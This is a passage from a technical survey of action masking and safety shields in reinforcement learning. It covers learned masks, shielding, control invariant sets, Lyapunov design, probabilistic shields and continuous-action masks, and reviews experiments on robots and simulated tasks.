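One mask slowed learning in simulated driving experiments by Delavari and colleagues. The car chose among 11 steering angles and two throttle settings, and the mask permitted only angles within two positions of the current one, which usually left 10 of the 22 combinations. The masked learner took 2.75 million steps to reach the target reward, while the unmasked learner took 1.88 million. The fastest learner took 1.02 million. It chose how much to change the steering angle rather than the angle itself, and needed a mask only near the ends of the steering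 range.

The masked car kept closer to the middle of its lane on most types of route. It completed all the straight routes, compared with half for the car with the full list, but only 25% of the drives with one turn, compared with 75%. There were just four one-turn routes. The car drove each of them five times and always took its most probable action, so the gap may be due to only two routes.

The mask in this study removed sudden steering movements, which a car sometimes needs, and it had no rule against collisions. A mask in the strategy game removed choices that could never achieve anything. That difference probably explains much of the disagreement, because removing useless actions saves the learner time, while removing merely unusual ones can leave it without a way to recover from mistakes.

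### Masks learned from data

The people who designed these masks could all state exactly which actions were invalid and had the information to check. Sometimes the rule is known but the robot can't tell whether it applies. For example, an engineer may know that a foot must not land on ice, but the robot only has a camera image.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, address this gap with a method called NSAM. They give the program logical rules, such as "a number may go in this cell only if the same number isn't already in its row or column". A neural network looks at the raw state, which may be a picture of a Sudoku board, and estimates which facts are true. A logical circuit gives zero probability to impossible combinations, such as two numbers in one cell. The program takes the most probable description of the board, checks each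 action against the rules, and masks those that fail. The network learns only from feedback on whether each move led to a violation.

On 16 puzzle tasks, between 0.1% and 6.1% of NSAM's attempts contained a violation by the end of training, depending on the task. Plain PPO's violation rate was above 98% on 14 of the 16 tasks. NSAM can also generalize from a single mistake. After training on one forbidden move, a PPO variant with a cost limit lowered the probability of only that move, while NSAM lowered the probabilities of four moves that the same rule excludes.

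NSAM's network learns to recognize violations from those that occur during training, and more occurred early on, when its mask was still poor. These violations are harmless on a Sudoku board, but a robot would have to fall to collect such labels, unless it could gather them in simulation. Even the finished mask is an estimate, and a 1% error rate would mean a fall in one of every hundred attempts. NSAM therefore reduces violations but lacks the hard constraint that Thing's supervisor enforced within its model.

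*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) treats finding the mask as a separate exploration problem. It argues that a learner wastes information if it treats a forbidden action as merely a low-reward one, because rewards are noisy and need averaging, whereas permission is a fixed yes or no. One attempt shows whether an action is allowed in a game, but it is less conclusive on a robot, where the same step may hold on one attempt and slip on the next.

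### Can the mask come off after training?

In the example with five actions, the network gave leg 1 a probability of 0.40 before the mask removed it. Masked actions have a gradient of zero, so no update in that stance lowered the leg's score. Changes to shared parameters might have moved the score by accident, but nothing in the training pushes it in the safe direction. If an engineer switched off the mask, the robot could immediately lift the leg that holds it up.

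Huang and Ontañón tested this by training with the mask and then evaluating without it. Scores fell from 40 to between 17 and 34, which they stress is still far better than the penalty learners scored on the larger maps. But the learner also picked an empty square between 64 and 165 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. It could recover from these mistakes by trying again on the next turn, which a robot that lifts a supporting leg can't do.

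The collapse was worse in the experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues. In Craftax, the return of their most elaborate network fell from 45.6 to −0.9 without the mask. Even in a simple corridor game, where masked and unmasked learners both did almost perfectly, removing the mask reduced returns from about 1.0 to 0.3 or less. They found that the network's internal descriptions of states where an action was valid and states where it was invalid remained very similar, which suggests that the network had not learned to distinguish them because the mask had always done so.

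Engineers may still want to remove a mask because it depends on information that exists only in simulation, such as the exact friction under each foot, or on a calculation too slow for the robot's onboard computer. They may also want to remove it because a cautious mask forbids some safe actions that a well-trained policy might use well.

Zabounidis and colleagues propose a compromise for cases where the information needed for the mask is missing. During training they keep the true mask but also make the network predict which actions are valid, with extra weight on errors that would change the policy's behavior most. After training, the predicted mask replaces the true one. In Craftax this gave a return of 43.2, compared with 48.8 for the same network with the true mask. A learner that had never had a mask reached 43.9, so the predicted mask keeps the policy usable but doesn't make it better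 than one trained without a mask. They report that the predictor was 99% accurate, which is impressive in a game. But if one in a hundred of a robot's chosen actions were wrongly permitted, it would make about five unsafe moves in the 500 steps that Thing took to learn its gait.

The case for leaving the mask on is therefore much stronger when a wrong action can break something and the robot can still compute the mask. An engineer who must run the robot without the mask can first switch it off in simulation and count how often the policy picks a forbidden action. A low count would be encouraging, but would cover only the states reached in the simulation.

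## Where does the knowledge in a mask come from, and what does it guarantee?

Suppose a wheeled robot is rolling towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs $v^2/2b = 4/4 = 1$ metre to stop. An action that leaves it half a metre from the wall at that speed is already unsafe, because the robot will hit the wall at about 1.4 metres per second even with the brakes fully on.

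A mask that checks only one step ahead would permit that action, because the next state isn't a collision. By the time it forbids anything, no safe action is left. Thing avoided this problem by walking quasi-statically, because it could stay where it was in any stable stance. A robot with momentum can't do that, so its mask has to allow only actions that lead to states from which it can still avoid a collision.

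### Why a safe action always remains

Let $d$ be the robot's distance from the wall and $v$ its speed. With these brakes it can stop in time if $d \ge v^2/4$. As the robot brakes, its stopping distance shrinks by exactly as much as its distance from the wall, so the condition continues to hold. The states with $d \ge v^2/4$ therefore form a *control invariant set*, meaning that in each of them some available action keeps the robot inside the set.

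If the robot makes a decision every half second, the mask at 2 metres per second follows from simple arithmetic:

| Action for the next half second | Distance covered | Distance needed to stop afterwards | Room needed now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.75 m | 0.25 m | 1.00 m |
| Keep the same speed | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 2.00 m |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 1.13 m | 1.56 m | 2.69 m |

At 2.3 metres from the wall, the mask removes only acceleration. At 1.5 metres, it leaves only braking.

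Krasowski and colleagues state the general proposition that a robot starting in a verified state always has a sequence of actions that keeps it safe. A state is *verified* if it has at least one verified action. An action is verified if a check has proved that every state it could lead to meets the safety requirements and has at least one verified action of its own.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts in a verified state, so it has a verified action. By definition, that action leads to a safe state with another verified action, and the same argument applies there. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner picks among the verified actions, so the guarantee holds even if it picks at random.

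The definition looks circular, because verifying an action requires verified actions in the next state. An engineer can avoid this circularity by computing a control invariant set beforehand and checking that an action can't lead out of it. Alternatively, the engineer can check the action together with a planned sequence of later actions that ends in a state where the robot can safely remain, such as a standstill. Either check may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

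### Writing the rule by hand, or computing it as a game

The easiest way to get this knowledge is to have an engineer write a rule, such as the braking formula above. These rules are quick to evaluate and easy to read, but the engineer has to foresee how they interact.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds after each switch, so up to 6 litres can flow in before it may close again. The correct limit for opening the valve is 93 litres. Forbidding it from opening at 99 litres or more might seem cautious to an engineer, but the valve could then open at 96 litres and the tank could overflow.

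Their method computes such limits automatically. The engineer writes the requirements in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step", so part of the tank's specification is

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big)$$

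The second half requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps. The engineer also supplies an *abstraction*, a coarse model with finitely many states that includes everything the real tank could do. The program then builds a component called a shield:

1. It combines the specification and the abstraction into a game between a controller, which sets the valve, and the environment, which decides how much water flows. The tank's game has 602 states.
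2. It deletes every state that breaks the specification.
3. It deletes every state from which the environment can force the game into a deleted state, and repeats this until nothing changes.
4. In each remaining state, it permits only the actions that lead to another remaining state whatever the environment does.

The remaining states are a control invariant set for the game. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses the same criterion: a state is safe if the controller has a strategy that never leaves the safe states, whatever the environment does. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres and keeps it open at low levels until the water reaches 4 litres. (A closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds, in which up to 3 litres can drain away.)

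A shield placed before the learner is an action mask, but a shield can also go after the learner and replace unsafe choices. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the list of permitted actions never becomes empty, and that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation. A coarser abstraction fits more environments, so it makes the shield stricter.

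In one test of shielding, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The program computed the shield in two seconds, and the shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The shield needed only information about which sides of the car were near a wall. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed to build a shield grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, so a designer would need to summarize a walking robot's state as compactly as Thing's five predicates do.

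The controller only has to succeed in environments that match the model. If the tank ever does something that the abstraction rules out, the game therefore counts as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. The guarantee no longer holds, and the basic design gives no warning of this.

### Checking the model as well as the action

Fulton and Platzer added such an alarm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). They describe the robot with a program that combines a controller's choices with differential equations for the robot's motion. An engineer then proves that no sequence of permitted choices breaks the safety requirement, using a theorem prover, which is software that checks every step of the proof. Because the proof uses formulas, it covers all positions and speeds without listing states.

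From the proved model, the software derives two formulas that a robot can evaluate while it runs. The *controller monitor* takes the current state and an action, and returns true if the proved controller could have chosen that action. It serves as the mask. The *model monitor* compares the last movement with the equations. If the braking robot was moving at 2 metres per second and braked for half a second, it should now be moving at 1 metre per second. If it is still moving at 1.6, the floor is probably wet and the proof no longer applies. (A real robot would need a model with some tolerance, or ordinary sensor noise would set off the monitor.)

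The monitor detects the wet floor only after the robot has braked on it. At 1.6 metres per second, the robot travels 0.8 metres in half a second, so an alarm doesn't replace a cautious model. Krasowski and colleagues report that Fulton and Platzer later extended the method to several candidate models, only one of which has to be correct.

Other methods calculate the *reachable set*, which contains every state the robot could be in after an action, given all the disturbances the model allows. The action passes if the whole set lies inside the control invariant set. When the boundaries of that set are flat, Krasowski and colleagues use a test of the form

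$$C c + |C G|\,\mathbf{1} \le q$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the reachable set, the columns of $G$ describe how far disturbances can push the robot away from it, and $C$ and $q$ describe the boundaries. Suppose a robot must not lean more than 10 degrees. The model predicts a lean of 7 degrees, a push could add 2, and an error in the measured state could add 1.5. The lean could reach 10.5 degrees, so the check rejects the action, even though the robot would usually stay well under the limit.

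The difficulty is again the size of the problem. One exact approach, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, can handle sets of almost any shape, but it becomes infeasible above about four state dimensions. A walking robot with twelve joints has 36 if its state includes the angles and speeds of the joints and the position, orientation and motion of the body. Methods that restrict the sets to simple shapes scale much better, but these shapes also enclose states that the robot can't reach, so the methods reject more safe actions.

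### Controllers that all make progress

An engineer can also design the actions so that none of them needs removing. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner switch between low-level controllers, as Thing did, but built every controller to move the system towards its goal. They measure progress with a *Lyapunov function* $L$, a number that is positive everywhere outside the goal. If every available action either reaches the goal or lowers $L$ by at least $\Delta$, the system reaches the goal within

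$$k = \left\lceil \frac{L(s)}{\Delta} \right\rceil$$

steps, whichever actions the learner picks. With $L = 2$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, that is at most 20 steps.

Perkins and Barto's main example is a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the motor has to swing it back and forth until it has enough energy to coast to the top. Pushing in the direction of motion always adds energy, so they built one controller that pushes this way at full strength and another that uses half strength, with a correction near positions where the motor and gravity would balance. $L$ is the energy still missing. The learner can't get the pendulum stuck or give it so much energy that it swings dangerously fast.

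The experiment compared this design with three less restricted ones, running each 25 times for 20,000 learning trials. The constant pushes listed in the table act in a fixed direction, whichever way the pendulum is moving.

| Actions available | Success in the first ten tests | Mean time, first ten tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
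| The same two, plus constant pushes | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant pushes only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant pushes and a balancing controller, without automatic coasting to the top | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

The restricted learner was by far the best at the start but the slowest at the end. The pendulum is barely moving whenever it changes direction, so a push in the direction of motion adds little energy. It is faster to push against the motion and turn the pendulum around quickly, but that briefly lowers its energy, so the restricted learner could never try it. Good controllers also aren't enough by themselves. The learner in the second row had both energy-raising controllers available, but some of its tests still ran out of time because it could also choose other actions.

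Perkins and Barto turned ordinary controllers into safe ones for a simulated robot arm with three joints. Their program ran a controller only while it lowered the Lyapunov function $L$ fast enough, and otherwise switched to one that was guaranteed to do so. The method suits tasks where the robot has to reach a state, stay in it or follow a path, but a suitable Lyapunov function may be hard to find. The safety guarantee is only that $L$ never rises above its starting value, so avoiding an obstacle in the region where $L$ is low would need a separate rule.

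When disturbances are random, it is usually unrealistic to guarantee progress at every step. For this case, Perkins and Barto prove a weaker result. If each step has some minimum nonzero chance of making progress, the system eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, though there is no fixed limit on how long that takes.

### When every action carries some risk

A strict shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If a robot could slip at any moment, such a shield could block nearly every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore proposes a method that builds a model of the environment's behavior and uses it to calculate the probability of a violation after each action. The shield then blocks an action only if it is riskier than the safest one by more than a set threshold.

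In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield permits an action if the robot could then get through the next $h$ steps safely with probability at least $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is fixed. To keep the calculation manageable, the shield does not count risks the robot has already taken. With $\theta$ at 1%, the robot could therefore take a new 1% risk at every decision, and its total risk would keep growing.

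Tracking past risks would help, but it can't fully solve the problem. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can both keep the total probability of a violation within a limit and permit every policy that does so. For example, a robot might be equally likely to find gravel or grass ahead, and on either one it can step safely or jump with a 20% chance of falling. If the limit is 10% per attempt, a policy that jumps only on gravel is acceptable, with a 10% risk, and so is one that jumps only on grass. A fully permissive shield must therefore allow both jumps, but then it also allows a policy that jumps on both surfaces, with a 20% risk. The robot encounters only one surface per attempt, so the shield can't distinguish these policies. The designer has to forbid some acceptable behavior or accept some excess risk.

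*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a degree of safety for each action, so a risky action becomes less likely but stays available. This lets the designer trade safety against reward but removes the hard constraint. *ProSh* (2025) includes risk in the state and does not require a given model. Its guarantee depends on how accurately a learned component, the backup critic, estimates risk. That estimate is likely to be least accurate early in training, when a physical robot most needs protection.

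### What the guarantees assume

Each hard guarantee in this section depends on a model that covers everything the real robot might do, a correct estimate of its state, a limit on disturbances, and a check that finishes in time. The braking robot shows how much these conditions cost. Suppose its brakes deliver at least $b_{\min} = 1.6$ m/s² on any floor it will meet, its distance sensor is wrong by at most $e = 0.1$ metres, and the brakes respond after $t = 0.1$ seconds. The safe distance becomes

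$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2 b_{\min}} + v\,t + e = 1.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.55 \text{ metres}$$

instead of 1 metre. The extra 55% buys a guarantee that still fails on a floor with less grip than the engineer assumed.

Engineers can test a model against recordings of the real robot and widen it until it includes all the recorded behavior, which Krasowski and colleagues call conformance checking. This is good evidence that the model covers the robot's behavior in similar conditions, but weak evidence for other conditions.

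Some disturbances have no natural limit, and the usual model of random noise allows very large values, though rarely, which rules out a hard guarantee. An engineer can assume that the noise stays within three standard deviations, which is true 99.7% of the time, but over 1,000 steps the noise will very probably exceed this limit at least once. This needn't cause an accident, but the proof no longer covers what happens next.

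The time available for each decision also limits the choice of method. A mask has to check every action on the list, so the time it takes grows in proportion to the length of the list. A robot that makes 50 decisions per second has 20 milliseconds for each. If one check takes a millisecond, five actions take 5 milliseconds, but Thing's 157 actions take 157 milliseconds, which is far too long. If there are finitely many states, the program can work out the answers in advance and look them up.

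What a mask guarantees also depends on what its designers count as a violation. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often exclude accidents the robot couldn't have prevented. A robot that has stopped would count as safe even if a person then ran into it.

### When no action passes the check

The induction proof shows that a robot that starts in a verified state will always have a verified action available while the assumptions hold. In practice, the robot can start in an unverified state, be pushed harder than the model allows, or run out of time for the calculation, so the designer has to choose a fallback beforehand.

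If the last check verified a whole sequence of actions ending in a safe state, the robot can continue with that sequence. This is probably the best option when a calculation was late, because the old plan is still valid, but an unexpected push may invalidate the plan. Many designs instead switch to a failsafe controller, such as one that brakes as hard as possible.

When no action is safe, probabilistic shields still allow the least unsafe options. The 2018 version can fall back on the safest action, while *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* permits every action whose probability of staying safe is within a small margin of the best. For example, if the braking robot is 0.9 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, no action is safe, but braking reduces the impact speed to about 0.6 metres per second.

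Fulton and Platzer's basic algorithm lets the learner take any action when the monitor detects that observed behavior doesn't match the model, because a model that has just been wrong is a poor basis for forbidding actions. They also turn the size of the mismatch into a reward signal that encourages the learner to return to states the model describes. In their preliminary simulations, this reduced the number of unsafe states. Allowing any action is hard to recommend on a legged robot, which may have only a fraction of a second to recover and no time to experiment.

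### When the mask is too strict

A mask can also fail by removing actions that are safe and useful. Krasowski and colleagues give the extreme example of a car that avoids all danger by standing at the side of the road forever. Training can't reveal this mistake, because the learner never tries the removed actions.

Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, tested masks based on human rules of thumb. Their three tasks come from business planning rather than robotics, but they show the difference between helpful and harmful rules unusually clearly.

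The first task was to keep a company's electricity use below a limit by switching off the air conditioning at most three times a day. Without a mask, the learner failed in all 100 test runs at every level of forecast error. A mask that allowed switching off only when the forecast was high raised the success rate to 100% with perfect forecasts and to 34% with the least accurate ones. The strictest mask did best here because an untrained learner wastes its three chances early in the day. In the second task, sorting cars before painting, a combination of masks roughly halved the number of color changes for the largest storage area.

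The third task was to reorder stock for a warehouse. The masks used a common rule that tops up the stock, including orders on their way, to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 18 and the warehouse has 5 items in stock or on order. The rule gives an order of 13, but the warehouse can only order in multiples of 10. One mask allowed only orders close to the rule's amount, in this case 10 or 20. The other allowed only orders at least as large as that amount, in this case 20 or more. Neither mask lets the learner order nothing and risk running out.

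When losing a sale cost four times as much as storing an item for one period, the masks reduced costs by 2% to 5%. When the two cost the same, the learner without a mask did best, and the masks raised costs by about 4% with fixed delivery times and by 9% to 16% with random ones. This pattern fits what is known about the rule, which approaches the best policy only as lost sales become very expensive. Stappert and colleagues trained one policy for each setting, however, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

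A robot's designer can make the same mistake by adding habits to a safety mask. The rule "never lift a leg that is holding the robot up" prevents a fall during quasi-static walking. "Always take short steps" may be good advice on most floors, but it could remove the long step that would save a stumbling robot. Such advice fits better in the reward, where the learner can overrule it. To test a doubtful rule, the designer can carry out the actions it blocks in simulation, let the best available controller take over, and count the falls. If the robot almost never falls, the rule is probably stricter than necessary.

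## How can a mask work when actions are continuous commands?

A designer can remove "lift leg 1" from a list of five actions, but a robot's target knee angle can take any value in a continuous range. The policy network usually outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the program samples the command from it. Any single command has probability zero, so removing commands one by one would have no effect. The mask has to change the distribution so that it produces only commands in the safe action set.

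### Squeezing the range

Krasowski and colleagues propose a simple way to do this, which is to squeeze the full range of commands onto the safe range:

$$\tilde a = (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}} + s_{\min}$$

Here $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the ends of the full range, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ those of the safe range. If commands run from −1 to 1 and the safe range is −0.4 to 0.4, a command of 0.5 becomes $1.5 \times 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The bell curve narrows but keeps its shape, so the robot explores the safe range in the same pattern as it would have explored the full one.

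The mapping also changes commands that were already safe, such as 0.3, which becomes 0.12. The same network output produces a different movement whenever the safe range changes. Krasowski and colleagues warn that updating the policy with the transformed command would make learning inconsistent, so the learner has to use the original 0.5.

The method requires the full range and the safe range to be boxes (one interval per motor) with the same centre. If the full range is centred on zero and the safe range is −0.2 to 1, the largest interval the method can use is −0.2 to 0.2, which excludes two thirds of the safe commands.

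Boxes fit even worse when safety depends on a combination of motors. For example, a drone with a left and a right rotor, each taking commands from −1 to 1, might stay level enough only if the two commands differ by at most 0.2. The safe commands then form a narrow diagonal strip, and the largest box that fits inside it covers about 5% of the strip's area. Restricted to this box, the drone could hardly climb, because climbing requires high commands on both rotors.

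### Masks for slanted safe sets

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, designed three masks for *convex* safe sets, in which the straight line between any two safe commands contains only safe commands. The diagonal strip is convex. They mostly describe such sets as *zonotopes*, shapes built from a centre $c$ and a number of directions called generators:

$$a = c + G\beta, \qquad -1 \le \beta_i \le 1$$

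Each column of $G$ is a generator, and $\beta_i$ sets how far to move along it. For the drone, one generator could be (0.9, 0.9), which changes both rotors together, and the other could be (0.1, −0.1), which changes the difference between them. This zonotope covers about 95% of the strip.

**The ray mask** pulls each command towards the centre of the safe set. The program draws a line from the centre through the command and measures how far it is along that line to the edge of the safe set ($\lambda_{\text{safe}}$) and to the edge of the full range ($\lambda_{\text{full}}$). It then shrinks the command's distance from the centre by the ratio of the two:

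$$a_{\text{safe}} = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda_{\text{full}}}\,(a - c)$$

If the safe range is −0.2 to 1, its centre is 0.4. Below the centre, the safe range extends 0.6 and the full range extends 1.4, so the mask multiplies a command's distance from the centre by 0.6/1.4. A command of −0.3 is 0.7 below the centre. The mask reduces that distance to 0.3, so the robot executes 0.1. Above the centre, both ranges end at 1, so a command of 0.7 is unchanged.

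The ray mask maps exactly one original command to each safe command. It compresses some regions of commands more than others, which changes their probability density. But the amount of compression depends only on the safe set, not on the network's parameters, so it doesn't affect the gradient. PPO can therefore make its usual update with the original command. Most of the extra computation goes into finding the edge of the zonotope, which requires solving a small optimisation problem for every command.

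**The generator mask** changes what the network outputs. For the drone, the policy chooses the two numbers in $\beta$ instead of two rotor commands, and the program multiplies them by the generators. An output of (0.5, 1) gives rotor commands of 0.55 and 0.35. If the policy has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the commands follow another normal distribution, with mean $c + G\mu$ and covariance $G\Sigma G^{\top}$. (A normal distribution has no hard edges, so the program must also clip each $\beta_i$ to its range.)

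With as many generators as motors, the usual update still applies as long as the generators point in independent directions. With more generators, several outputs produce the same command, and the gradient for the mean becomes

$$\nabla_{\mu} \log \pi_m = G^{\top}(G\Sigma G^{\top})^{-1}(a_{\text{safe}} - c - G\mu)$$

This converts the difference between the executed command and the average command back into generator coordinates. The mask itself needs only one matrix multiplication. The number of generators must be the same in every state because the network has a fixed number of outputs during training.

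**The distributional mask** is the closest relative of the mask for a finite list. It sets the density outside the safe set to zero and renormalises the rest:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\int_{A_{\text{safe}}} \pi(b \mid s)\,db} \quad \text{for safe } a$$

This mask cuts off the policy's probability distribution outside the safe set and leaves safe commands where they are. Drawing a command from the truncated distribution is difficult, so the program starts at a point in the safe set, picks a random direction, draws a new point along that line, and repeats this $N^3$ times for $N$ motors, or 216 times for six motors. The correct gradient also includes the integral of the policy's probability density over the safe set. This integral is too hard to differentiate for a zonotope, so Stolz and colleagues treat it as a constant. Doing so resembles the mistake of masking the draw but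 not the update in the discrete case, and they suggest it may explain why this mask converged slightly worse.

### Four tasks, one of them a walker

Stolz and colleagues compared the masks with plain PPO and with a learner whose unsafe commands were replaced with random safe ones. They trained each version ten times on four simulated tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal behind a round obstacle. In two others, a drone had to hold its position, moving either in a vertical plane or in 3D. The fourth was Walker2D, a standard two-legged figure with six motors. The table gives the average return after training.

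| | Point | Drone in a plane | Drone in 3D | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commands allowed | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% |
| Plain PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Random safe replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

All three masks beat plain PPO on the first three tasks, but on both drones random replacement did about as well as the masks. Stolz and colleagues suggest from those tasks that masking has the advantage when the safe set isn't too small a share of the full range. The walker doesn't fit that pattern, since its safe set was the smallest share and the masks still did far better than replacement.

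The walker's mask limited the combined size of the six motor commands, as if a battery could deliver only so much power. The limit was the same in every state. About 92% of possible commands break it, and an attempt ended as soon as one did, so plain PPO got little practice at walking. Without the limit, plain PPO scored slightly higher than the ray mask but almost always used commands the limit would have forbidden. The result is good evidence that a walker can learn under a fixed limit on its commands, but because the limit had nothing to do with falling, it is not evidence that a mask can keep a walker upright.

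On the walker, the ray mask outperformed the generator mask by less than the spread between runs. Stolz and colleagues attribute the gap to the 36 generators they used to approximate the round power limit, which gave the network 36 outputs for six motors. In early tests with 12 generators, which approximated the limit more crudely and cautiously, the generator mask did better than the ray mask. On this task, computation with the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as with plain PPO, and with the ray mask 2.7 times as long. They left out the distributional mask because it would have taken about 170 times as long.

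### Moving safe commands less

The ray mask shares one drawback with interval squeezing, which is that it changes commands that were already safe. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, generalise it so that the designer can choose how far each command moves along its ray. The rule may be any function that keeps the order of commands along the ray and ends inside the safe set. Their *hyperbolic* version is

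$$a_{\text{safe}} = c + \lambda_{\text{safe}}\,\frac{\tanh(\lambda_a/\lambda_{\text{safe}})}{\tanh(\lambda_{\text{full}}/\lambda_{\text{safe}})}\,d$$

where $\lambda_a$ is the command's distance from the centre and $d$ is its direction. The function $\tanh$ rises almost in a straight line at first and then flattens out. With a safe range of −0.4 to 0.4 inside −1 to 1, the two versions give:

| Original command | Linear ray mask | Hyperbolic ray mask |
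|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The generalised mask needs a *star-shaped* safe set, meaning that a straight line from the centre to any safe command stays inside the set. Every convex set is star-shaped, and so are some non-convex sets, such as an L-shape with its centre in the corner, but a ring is not. Often the designer knows which states are safe and has to work out the safe commands from them. Walter and colleagues prove that these commands form a convex set if the safe states form a zonotope and a linear model with bounded error describes how commands change the state.

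Their main learner used a simulator that can calculate directly how a small change in a command would change the reward. That information has to pass back through the mask. In the example above, the linear ray mask shrinks it to 0.4 of its size along the ray, because a change of 1 in the original command changes the executed command by only 0.4. (Moving an unsafe command to the nearest safe one can erase this information completely.)

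Walter and colleagues tested the masks on a pendulum, a drone and the battery and heat pump of a simulated household, with ten runs each. On the pendulum, the basic ray mask matched unsafe training. On the drone, it did worse, with a return of −251 against −157 for unsafe training. The best safeguarded result on the drone came from the hyperbolic mask with a small penalty for the distance between original and executed commands. In the household task, the effect of the basic ray mask depended heavily on the learning algorithm. It improved the main learner's return from about −114,000 to −8,800 but lowered PPO's from about −2,700 to −339,000.

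The ray mask also made training on the pendulum 7.5 to 10 times slower than without a safeguard. Much of that time went into finding the centre of the safe set, which the program had to derive from the safe states at each step. Finding the centre would be much faster if the designer could supply the set directly.

### A ray mask on robot arms

For a robot arm in a cluttered bin, nobody can write down the safe set as a formula. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, estimate it by sampling and then apply a ray mask to a policy that has already finished training. Their method needs the positions and sizes of nearby objects and a simulator that can report whether a given pose of the arm would hit something. For each command:

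1. The program starts with a box containing every pose the arm could reach in one step.
2. It draws 1,024 random poses from the box, adds some around the current and the proposed pose, and checks them all for collisions.
3. If too many collide, it searches between each colliding pose and the arm's planned path for the last free one, and cuts off the region beyond it with a flat boundary. It then samples again, for up to 12 rounds.
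4. The result is a *polytope*, a convex shape with flat sides. The ray mask shortens the command if the polytope ends before the box does in that direction.

The rays start from the arm's current pose rather than the centre of the safe set, so the arm keeps moving in the direction the policy chose, but less far. If the sampling test still fails after 12 rounds, a fallback controller moves the arm away from obstacles, towards the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the polytope.

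The guarantee is that, with at least 99.5% probability, no more than 2% of the polytope's volume is in collision. For a sequence of eight commands, the chance that at least one polytope exceeds that 2% limit could be as high as 4%. The guarantee covers the polytope as a whole, not the command the arm executes. Beaudin and colleagues assume the command is like a random draw from the polytope, but a policy that keeps steering towards an obstacle could choose colliding commands far more often than a random draw would. At their settings, the formula behind the guarantee also appears to require about 2,100 samples per test, twice the number they list. The experiments are therefore more convincing than the formal bound.

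In simulation, a Franka Panda arm had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin and drop it into another. Beaudin and colleagues ran 200 attempts and compared X-Safe with RAIL, a safeguard that corrects commands using reachable sets and a simplified model of the arm.

| | Success | Time steps in collision | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 steps |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 steps |
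| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 steps |

(The paper's text gives X-Safe's collision rate as 0.02%.) Even 0.04% amounts to about 0.4 colliding steps per attempt, so the arm still touched things. X-Safe changed the command in 54% of time steps, compared with 22.5% for RAIL, because it slows the arm near obstacles even when the proposed command is safe. The fallback controller was active in only 4% of steps, but when Beaudin and colleagues replaced it with one that simply stopped the arm, success fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck close to obstacles.

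They also tested a real seven-joint arm, the xArm7, using a camera-based policy. It succeeded in 64% of 25 runs without an obstacle. With an obstacle in its usual path, it succeeded in 52% and hit something every time. With X-Safe it succeeded in 44% and hit nothing, though successful runs took 97 seconds on average instead of 54. The remaining failures came from a loop in which the policy pushed the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback pushed it back. A person also tried to steer the arm into obstacles, and X-Safe kept it away from them.

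With no collisions in 25 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one run in nine, at the 95% confidence level. The obstacles also stood still most of the time, and Beaudin and colleagues leave moving ones, such as people, to future work. The policies had never trained with the mask, which probably lowered their success rate.

### Movements that respect joint limits

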